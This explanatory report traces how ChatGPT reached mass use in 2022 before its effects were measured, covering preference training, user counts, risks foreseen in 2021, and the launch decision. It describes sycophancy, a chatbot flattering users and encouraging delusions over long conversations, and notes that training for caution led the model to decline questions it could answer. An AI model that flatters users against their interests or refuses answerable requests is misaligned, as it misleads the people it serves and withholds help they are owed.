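# The release of language models to the mass public before their risks were understood

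## How did language models reach hundreds of millions of people within months?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, put it online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Within about two months it had tens of millions of users, and by one widely repeated estimate 100 million. By then, no one had measured most of its effects on the people who used it. OpenAI presented the launch as part of "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive AI systems to real users and using what it observes to make later ones safer. The main dispute about the release is whether what OpenAI learned made up for the exposure, meaning how many people used the system, and for how long, before anyone measured its effects on them. The exposure grew so large partly because of how language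 models work and partly because of a decision that OpenAI nearly did not make.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economic research team with the Harvard economist David Deming, gives the standard account of how a language model works. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text, w₁, …, wₙ, and gives every possible next word a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ). A program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The units are actually tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The function is a neural network with billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

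Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The model can then continue text, but it does not yet act as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions like it, because web pages often list similar questions together.

The second stage trains the predictor to answer requests. Its central technique is preference training, which trains a model on human judgements of which answers are better. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its large model of 2020. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a sample of requests, and OpenAI trained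 GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used rankings for some 33,000 requests to train a separate reward model, which predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model so that its answers scored highly with the reward model. The last two steps can be repeated with fresh rankings of the improved model's answers.

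Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced somewhat less toxic text but was not measurably less biased. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it still invented facts, and that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

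A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at the time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 and an ordinary one a few years later. The label matters for safety because, when such a model is released, nobody has experience with anything equally capable. ChatGPT was an odd case because software developers could already use related models. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Much of what was new in November 2022 was therefore who could use the technology and how easily.

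### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI had spent nearly four years gradually widening access to its models. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it was concerned about misuse. Anyone who wanted to run GPT-2 had to download the weights and use code, so its users were mostly programmers and researchers.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and offered an application programming interface (API), which let other people's software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI said it was starting with a private beta, for which people had to request access, because it could not foresee every consequence of the technology. Developers also had to pass a review before releasing a GPT-3 product to the public. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was and who would use it. OpenAI said it chose an API partly for income, partly because most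 organisations could not afford to run models of that size, and partly because it could withdraw access if people misused the model.

By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI figures reported by VentureBeat. That November OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for access, saying this was possible because of progress on its safeguards, including a free content filter and early instruction-following models. It continued to review applications before they went live.

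OpenAI also released DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, in steps. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022 and began adding 1,000 users a week in April. It brought in over a million people through a priced beta that summer, then opened access without a waitlist in September.

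Anyone with a free OpenAI account could use ChatGPT on launch day, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI had built the application itself, so it had no outside developer to review.

### How many users, and how good the counts are

ChatGPT had more than a million registered users by 5 December 2022, five days after launch. Chatterji and colleagues reported this figure from inside OpenAI, and it is about as reliable as any from ChatGPT's early history.

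The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth is less reliable. At the start of February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), their note used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic from outside, and put the average at 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double December's level. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, reports a UBS figure of 57 million for the end of December. It also repeats the comparison that made the estimate famous, that TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. The estimate was loose. Within days of the first reports, *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) cited a figure of 123 million from a UBS note.

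A press report from the same weeks, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, gave ChatGPT "more than 30 million users" and roughly five million visits a day. The software developer Simon Willison thought this much more reliable than the UBS number, which relied on Similarweb's extrapolations from sources such as browser extensions. Part of the gap may come from counting different things. ChatGPT required an account until April 2024, so a visitor who left at the sign-up page could have appeared in a traffic estimate but not in OpenAI's own count. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a History.com page, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. That is about 36 million people in the United States alone, so either growth continued fast through February or the 30 million figure was already too low.

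Good evidence supports tens of millions of users within two months, but not 100 million. The claim that ChatGPT's growth set a record also depends on the UBS estimate. OpenAI's data show over 100 million weekly users a year after launch, so ChatGPT must have passed 100 million monthly users within its first year, but the data don't show when. The difference matters less for the question of exposure, because nobody had prepared for even 30 million users.

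From late 2023 the record consists mainly of weekly counts that OpenAI itself announces. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, collects them:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT, as announced |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
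| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

These figures come from the company that makes the product, and they count accounts and browsers. Chatterji and colleagues caution that the totals somewhat exceed the number of people, since one person may hold two accounts or use two devices without logging in.

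Two independent sets of browsing records are consistent with the growth OpenAI reported. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) finds similarly rapid growth in ChatGPT use on home computers, though it probably undercounts use because it excludes phones and offices. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) separates the spread of ChatGPT to new households from heavier use by existing ones. Between October 2024 and July 2025, the average number of monthly ChatGPT sessions across all households tripled. Growth in the share of households using ChatGPT alone accounts for 65.5% of the increase, growth in sessions per household using it alone for 14.9%, and the two acting together for the remaining 19.6%. These percentages imply that the share of households using ChatGPT rose about 2.3-fold and the sessions of each such household about 1.3-fold. OpenAI's weekly user count, which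 covers a different population, rose 2.8-fold over the same months.

Exposure also depends on how much people use the models, and total use grew faster than the number of users. Chatterji and colleagues report that weekly messages rose more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, to 18 billion. Every cohort of users, including the earliest, was sending more messages per person than it had at first.

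ChatGPT's growth eventually slowed. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that it reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after a backlash against the GPT-5 model and stronger competition. Google also claimed a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed over a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that monthly counts are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones.

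### What made the spread possible

People could use ChatGPT by typing a sentence, whereas most software takes some learning. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal" and that people would talk to the computer and get what they wanted (thread preserved in Willison, 2025). GPT-3 had also taken plain text, but its users had to "program" it with a few examples of the pattern they wanted continued, and success varied with the task.

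Preference training removed most of the need for that skill. People could state a request once, in their own words, and usually get an attempt at it. The dialogue format also let them correct a poor answer with a follow-up. These changes explain why ChatGPT reached a wider public than GPT-3, since both were general models running on OpenAI's servers. They also had a safety drawback. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers. A raw model's failures tend to be obvious, but a newcomer gets no such signal from a wrong answer that is fluent and well organised.

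One model served many purposes, so OpenAI did not have to find a market before launching ChatGPT. Students, programmers and people planning dinner all used the same page, and any of them could discover a use that OpenAI had not planned. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise in messages per person partly to better models and partly to users slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do.

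Users needed no new equipment because the model ran in data centres and could be reached from a browser on an old laptop. Hardware was a constraint for OpenAI, whose servers often overloaded, as ITIF noted in February 2023. Running the model centrally also meant that OpenAI could change it for all users without anyone installing anything.

Each answer was cheap enough to give away. OpenAI charged nothing during the research preview, and by February 2023 it was testing a $20-a-month subscription for users who wanted more. In August 2026 it lifted the message limits on ordinary text chat for free accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. PYMNTS cites a forecast that the company would burn $25 billion in cash during 2026, so investors' money has also helped pay for free access. OpenAI gives a principled reason too, saying that society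 should treat access to AI as "a basic right".

In 2022, no law in the United States, where OpenAI is based, required a developer to get a licence for a general chatbot or show a regulator test results before offering it to the public.

Other technologies lacked one or more of these conditions. Hundreds of millions of people heard of DeepMind's AlphaGo when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, but a system that plays Go is useful only to people who play Go. Self-driving cars meet a need that nearly everyone has, but each new passenger needs a seat in a vehicle with costly sensors. In California, where much of the industry works, a company also needs state permits both to test without a driver and to carry the public. A new medicine may be cheap to manufacture and easy to swallow, but the law requires its maker to spend years testing it on successively larger groups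 of people before selling it. Limited usefulness, hardware and law restricted how quickly people could be exposed to these technologies, while the only comparable limit on a chatbot in a browser was the developer's own decision about releasing it.

### No defined use, no defined test

A general-purpose product also has no specified use around which its maker can design a test. A regulator approves a drug for a named condition at a named dose, so the maker knows whom to recruit for the trial and what to count as success. A self-driving car has one task, and its operator can count collisions per mile.

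OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into 24 categories, including translation, recipes, mathematical calculation, health advice and fiction. In the sample that Chatterji and colleagues studied, about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% concerned programming and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is some 50 million messages a day. A tester with limited time might well leave out relationships and personal reflection because they make up such a small share of messages, even though at this scale a use that rare can involve more people than most products ever reach.

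Before ChatGPT existed, Ouyang and colleagues had concluded that public datasets do not reflect how people use language models. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and contractors judged the models' answers to real customers' requests. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline in 73% of comparisons, and the other two models in 27% and 30%. Nearly half of the requests in OpenAI's own sample asked for free writing, which has no single correct answer.

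To fix this, they built the test from requests by customers whose data they had kept out of training. This approach is sensible, but its drawback is that a realistic test of a general model comes from users of an earlier release and covers only people like them. These customers were early adopters experimenting with a developer's tool, mostly in English. ChatGPT's users turned out to be different. By 2025, people under 26 were sending nearly half of all adult messages, and use was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries.

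Developers can test a general model for any fault they have already thought of, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias. But they cannot show that their list of faults is complete. OpenAI acknowledged this at the launch, when it hoped for feedback "on issues that we are not already aware of" and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports.

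The company had also once treated generality as a danger in itself. Its 2020 rules described open-ended applications, which let people freely generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as "especially susceptible to misuse", and recommended constraints such as limits on topic, length and access. ChatGPT closely matches that description. In 2022, OpenAI said its safeguards had improved. It said preference training had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs, and a filter now warned about or blocked some kinds of content, though it expected the filter to miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. These changes are a reason to think the risk had fallen, but they do not replace the missing test.

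### The chatbot that Google kept back

The mass release depended on more than the technology, since Google had it and did not release it widely. Google had demonstrated its model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), at its developer conferences. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, which Google denied. The public could try only a restricted version, in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

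About two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's employees asked their leaders at a company meeting whether this had been a missed opportunity. CNBC obtained an account of the answers, which several outlets relayed. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would do more damage to its reputation, as BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* summarised. Dean said that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", as Entrepreneur quoted him. The specific worry, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, was answers that sound right but are badly wrong, the same fault that OpenAI listed first among ChatGPT's limitations. Both companies knew of this fault but drew opposite conclusions about release. They were also in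 different positions, since people already relied on Google for correct answers, while OpenAI had no such product to damage.

Google's leaders have since given different explanations for not releasing a chatbot sooner. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Pichai said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that the company would probably have launched it a few months later, NDTV reported. He again described the delay as a choice in a podcast interview covered by The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). According to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, he said in that interview that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had not refined it enough with human feedback. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was more critical of the company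 in a talk at Stanford, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) dates to December 2025. He said Google had underinvested and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

These executives were explaining a commercial setback, and prudence is a more flattering explanation than slowness. The remarks about toxicity also weaken the claim that LaMDA was ChatGPT's equal, because if Google had done less preference training, it lacked some of what made ChatGPT usable. But OpenAI had published its method in March 2022, and by the time ChatGPT launched, DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, had presented its own chatbot, Sparrow. Sparrow was trained with human feedback and could look things up on the internet, but DeepMind published it as research and did not open it to the public. Google could have built a chatbot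 like ChatGPT, but its leaders preferred to wait. Pichai estimated that the wait would have been short, so OpenAI's decision may have brought mass-market chatbots forward by months rather than years.

OpenAI almost waited as well. According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison, the company shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that nobody there had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. Willison infers from the press reports that OpenAI released it mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

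OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to reach a mass public. According to a press account that Willison (2023) reproduces, some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. OpenAI did not intend a release on this scale, but it also set no limit that would have held if the guesses were wrong. It had set such a limit for DALL·E 2 in April, when it admitted 1,000 new users a week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had about 9,000 users when UBS published its estimate of 100 million.

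## Which risks were known when ChatGPT was released?

By the end of 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers had described most of its risks in print. Some, such as false statements, bias and spam, were already visible in existing models. Researchers had plausibly predicted others, such as emotional reliance, persuasion and effects on education and work, but no one had measured them. Two later problems were largely unforeseen in the form they took: long conversations that reinforced users' delusions, and a mass product that flattered its users.

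### Two forecasts from 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known warning. It called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. People still dispute that description, but the paper's predictions depend more on how readers behave than on how models work. Readers of fluent text assume that somebody meant it, so they tend to trust it even when nobody is accountable for its truth. Because models learn from web text full of prejudice, the paper predicted that they would repeat and amplify bias. It also predicted that people would use models to write term papers, run social media accounts and fill extremist message boards with invented sympathisers, and it warned that attackers could extract personal data that a model had memorised in training.

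*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written by a team mostly at DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms specific to conversation with a machine, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. It marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Bias was an observed risk. In one test the paper cited, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

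Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on abilities several years away. They also thought they had probably missed some risks "that depend, for their visibility, on the passage of time". Their list became a standard reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many lists of AI risks, took an updated version of it as a starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited in the review.

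OpenAI cited neither paper in its launch post, and the limitations that it listed there covered only part of the same ground:

| Risk | Who listed it in 2021 | OpenAI's launch post |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Both papers | Acknowledged |
| Bias | Both papers | Acknowledged |
| Spam, fraud and other misuse | Both papers | Acknowledged in general terms |
| Misplaced trust in a human-like system | Both papers | Not mentioned |
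| Manipulation of users in conversation | Weidinger and colleagues | Not mentioned |
| Cheating by students | Bender and colleagues | Not mentioned |
| Damage to jobs and creative work | Weidinger and colleagues | Not mentioned |
| Flattery of users | Neither | Only a related bias, towards long answers |
| Delusions reinforced in long conversations | Neither | Not mentioned |

### Harms already seen in existing models

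False statements were the fault OpenAI knew best. Its launch post gave three reasons why they were hard to fix. The company had no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Example answers written by people could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, not the information the writer has. If a trainer writes a confident, correct answer about something the model has no information on, the model learns to sound confident even when it lacks the information.

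Weeks before ChatGPT's release, the public had seen the same fault in another company's model. Meta, which owns Facebook, released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022 and took it offline after three days, as MIT Technology Review (2022) recalled on the day ChatGPT launched. Galactica had generated false research, and its failure added to the ChatGPT team's doubts about releasing a chatbot, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had pushed for the release, told MIT Technology Review that the company had made some progress on invented answers but that the problem was "far from solved". Galactica was a weaker guide to how people would receive a general chatbot, because invented research is a worse fault in a tool for scientists than in a free demonstration.

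In the first week of December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked it some basic questions about information security and found most of the answers plausible but wrong. He wrote that the danger was that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". On 10 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now". VentureBeat (2023) quoted both remarks six months after the launch. By then, lawyers in New York were in trouble for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

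The prediction about bias came true, but less conspicuously than in earlier chatbots. Both 2021 papers had warned of openly abusive text as well as subtle stereotypes. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3, released earlier in 2022, got it to produce racist hate speech almost immediately, and Microsoft's Tay had failed in a similar way in 2016. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* said ChatGPT seemed a clear improvement on both, at least at first glance. But OpenAI still warned of biased behaviour, and its preference training had not measurably reduced bias in InstructGPT. Weidinger and colleagues had explained that subtle bias is hard to catch because it may only be visible across many outputs. If a model writes fantasy stories in which the villain is never a woman, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with any one story.

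The forecasts of misuse were most accurate about ordinary dishonesty. Two years after the launch, The Verge counted spam, scams and college term papers among ChatGPT's most distinctive uses. The warning about extremist forums had a weaker basis, an experiment in which researchers got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. The experiment showed that the model could produce such text, but not that extremist groups would find it worth using.

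### Harms predicted but not measured

Weidinger and colleagues treated conversation itself as a source of risk. They predicted that a chatbot's human-like manner would lead people to overestimate it and use it unsafely, and that chatting would create new ways to manipulate people or exploit their trust. They did not name emotional attachment among their 21 risks, although they listed users' "psychological vulnerabilities" among the possible harms. They also expected automation to lower the quality of some jobs and undermine parts of the creative economy. The clearest forecast about education was Bender and colleagues' remark about term papers, which concerned cheating and not whether students who used a chatbot honestly would learn less.

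OpenAI's launch post did not mention reliance, persuasion or lost learning. The company asked users to report problematic outputs, especially harmful ones that could occur in ordinary use. Such reports are good for collecting wrong or offensive answers, but much less useful for detecting effects that can build up over weeks of conversation while each answer looks acceptable. To measure those effects, researchers have to follow the same people over time and compare them with people who do not use the system. OpenAI announced no such study with the launch.

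The company had some early evidence of heavy use. Before the release, about 50 friends and family members of the team tried a prototype. One researcher, Liam Fedus, told The Verge that about 10% of them used it every day. Another, Christina Kim, recalled that two startup founders used it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team first took the trial as a sign of weak demand and later as a sign that people would keep using the product. The founders may have been working, so their hours are not evidence of emotional dependence. But Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, emailed every tester daily, so the team could easily have asked how such heavy use was affecting them.

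Users' attachment to ChatGPT still surprised OpenAI nearly three years after its release. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the old model that OpenAI quickly brought it back. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected the backlash, according to Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*.

Outside observers also recognised risks but did not foresee their scale. Soon after the launch, a columnist in the Deccan Herald predicted that ChatGPT could spread misinformation and make it easier to cheat on essays, but considered its potential for harm and good "at least for now, quite limited". The columnist was reassured by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who said the company was monitoring misuse and quickly correcting evident harms. Many schools soon banned ChatGPT over cheating, before anyone could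 have measured its effect on learning.

### Faults that took an unforeseen form

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably sycophantic. That year journalists and doctors described people whose delusions chatbots had encouraged over long conversations.

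OpenAI already had much of the information it needed to foresee sycophancy. In the launch post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was too wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also cited research on over-optimisation, in which a model trained too hard against an imperfect reward model keeps scoring higher while its answers get worse. Trainers' preference for agreement can make a model sycophantic in the same way that their preference for length can make it wordy.

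OpenAI's launch post presented a related improvement as a selling point. It compared two models' replies to a request about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the date and wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to pretend that he had come. So OpenAI knew that a model might go along with a user's false belief, and it had worked on the problem in cases that a historical date could settle. The problem is harder when a user believes that strangers are following him, because the model has no such fact to check. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival company, were already measuring sycophancy and published their results within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

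The delusions were harder to predict because they involved a combination of an agreeable system, hours of private conversation and a vulnerable person. They may also have depended on changes that OpenAI made later. At launch, ChatGPT could use only about the last 3,000 words of a conversation, and it carried nothing over to the next one until OpenAI began testing a memory feature in 2024. But as early as 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

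### How OpenAI decided to launch

The team members The Verge interviewed remembered arguing mostly about whether the product was good enough. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, or for a more polished chatbot. Others worried that competitors would launch first. Schulman and Altman thought it was important to release AI to the public quickly. In mid-November, Schulman made the final decision to launch on November 30.

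The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare. Kim said much of the system already existed but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities, so the team concentrated on red teaming, deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly. Turley said he would not have released ChatGPT just before a holiday if he had known how big it would become. He had expected to come back afterwards and see what people wanted from an AI assistant.

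According to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), the release was so low-key that many OpenAI employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. At least one safety researcher was involved, since the launch post credits Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models follow human intentions. But OpenAI evidently did not think its safety staff as a whole needed to prepare for the launch.

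The Atlantic reported that the highest guess staff made about first-week users was 100,000. The Verge, however, describes a poll on Slack, the company's internal chat service, in which most guesses ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 and one person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. The accounts may describe separate polls, or people may remember the same one differently.

OpenAI's board was responsible for overseeing the company on behalf of its nonprofit parent. Helen Toner, a member at the time, has said that nobody told the board about the launch beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). She had helped to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board after his return. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a statement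 from OpenAI, its new chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. According to PYMNTS, he added that an independent review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't contradict her statement about the launch.

Toner repeated her account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings"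 and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew.

Both women had reasons to be critical of Altman, but their accounts agree, and Taylor and Altman did not dispute the basic fact in their replies. An innocent explanation is that ChatGPT's makers saw it as a small demonstration based on a type of model that developers could already use, and a board does not normally review every demonstration. Even so, the directors had no chance to ask about its risks before the public began using it.

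### Not knowing, not measuring and not looking

Reinforced delusions come closest to a harm that nobody had imagined and that OpenAI therefore could not have tested for. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made false statements, but not how much harm they would do. It gave no error rate in the launch post, and the harm depended heavily on who would use the system. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that early adopters were comfortable double-checking ChatGPT's answers, but that most people should be able to rely on it "like any other tool", which they could not yet do.

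The number of users mattered just as much. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. It would harm about five people among 50,000 users, the top of the usual range in the Slack poll, and about 3,000 among 30 million. A trial with 50 people would almost certainly miss the problem, because it would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one case (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰).

Researchers had already named the risks concerning emotional reliance, persuasion and learning, or similar ones, so "failure to look" is a better description for these. Bender and colleagues had recommended a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find possible causes. It requires no users and little money. When the ChatGPT team described the two weeks before the launch, they mentioned red teaming but no exercise of this kind.

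OpenAI can fairly argue that it had little reason to commission studies of dependence before launching a demonstration that it expected to draw tens of thousands of users. That argument is much weaker for the months that followed, because OpenAI knew within days that most of its staff had greatly underestimated the number of users. Within weeks the team was releasing updates based on user feedback. As an example of what these updates addressed, The Verge cites ChatGPT's tendency to write overly long answers.

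## What is the argument for learning by release?

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is that developers learn to make AI safe largely by watching people use it, and that they should learn from weak systems before anyone builds strong ones. OpenAI makes this argument most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", so it proposed to release less powerful systems first and adapt as it went.

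Across this post and several others, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose system.
2. Real use reveals faults and abuses that laboratory tests miss.
3. Early failures are small, and their lessons carry over to stronger systems.
4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and people adapt partly by using it.
5. AI improves gradually enough for the lessons of one system to arrive before a much more dangerous system does.

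If all five are true, a developer does less harm by releasing a series of gradually improving systems than by working in private and then releasing a powerful one.

There is good evidence that developers fail to foresee uses and that users find faults. The argument depends more on the claims that early failures are small and that progress is gradual. If those claims were false, a developer would still learn from a release, but the failures might do too much harm or the lesson might come too late. The claim about society is partly separate, because people could benefit from early experience of AI even if OpenAI learned nothing from them.

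The argument compares early release with late release, and assumes that someone will build the technology either way. OpenAI wrote that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. If models improve at the same pace whether or not the public can use them, holding them back makes the public's first encounter with them more abrupt. The case for early release is weaker if releasing models speeds up their development. OpenAI recognised this, and listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day make it change its plans.

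### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI's first gradual release began in February 2019, when the company announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version of it. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent model, so withholding GPT-2 could at most allow time for discussion.

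In May, OpenAI adopted a plan to release larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, leaving time for people to study each version and evaluate its effects. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month, one about half the size in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. Each step depended, at least in principle, on what the previous one had shown. In August, for example, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size version, could still change its plan for releasing the full model.

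When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported what it had learned in nine months. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gain from the half-size to the full version as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

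The most specific of these findings came from OpenAI's own tests and from research partners, some of whom had versions the public did not. Public use mainly showed that no harm had been reported. The GPT-2 release is therefore better evidence for widening access slowly than for learning from the public.

The plan also could only partly hold the technology back. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and one announced that he would publish his copy in deliberate defiance. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give the field a "test case" for more powerful models.

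### From more users to more models

By 2022 OpenAI was widening access to its models mainly by admitting more users and allowing more uses. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) describes the approach it used for GPT-3 and its successors. The first-named author, Miles Brundage, had also worked on the GPT-2 announcement. He and his colleagues conceded that the models' risks and wider effects were still "poorly understood". OpenAI's approach was to test a model for foreseeable risks, start with a small group of users, try new uses with a few customers, limit and monitor usage, and review what went wrong. It would learn as much as it could "at small scale" and apply the lessons before any larger launch.

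One small pilot study shows how release could correct a wrong forecast. OpenAI had limited the length of text that GPT-3 could produce because it expected propagandists to want long articles. When it studied longer outputs, it found that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI also reported that misuse often took forms other than those it had feared most.

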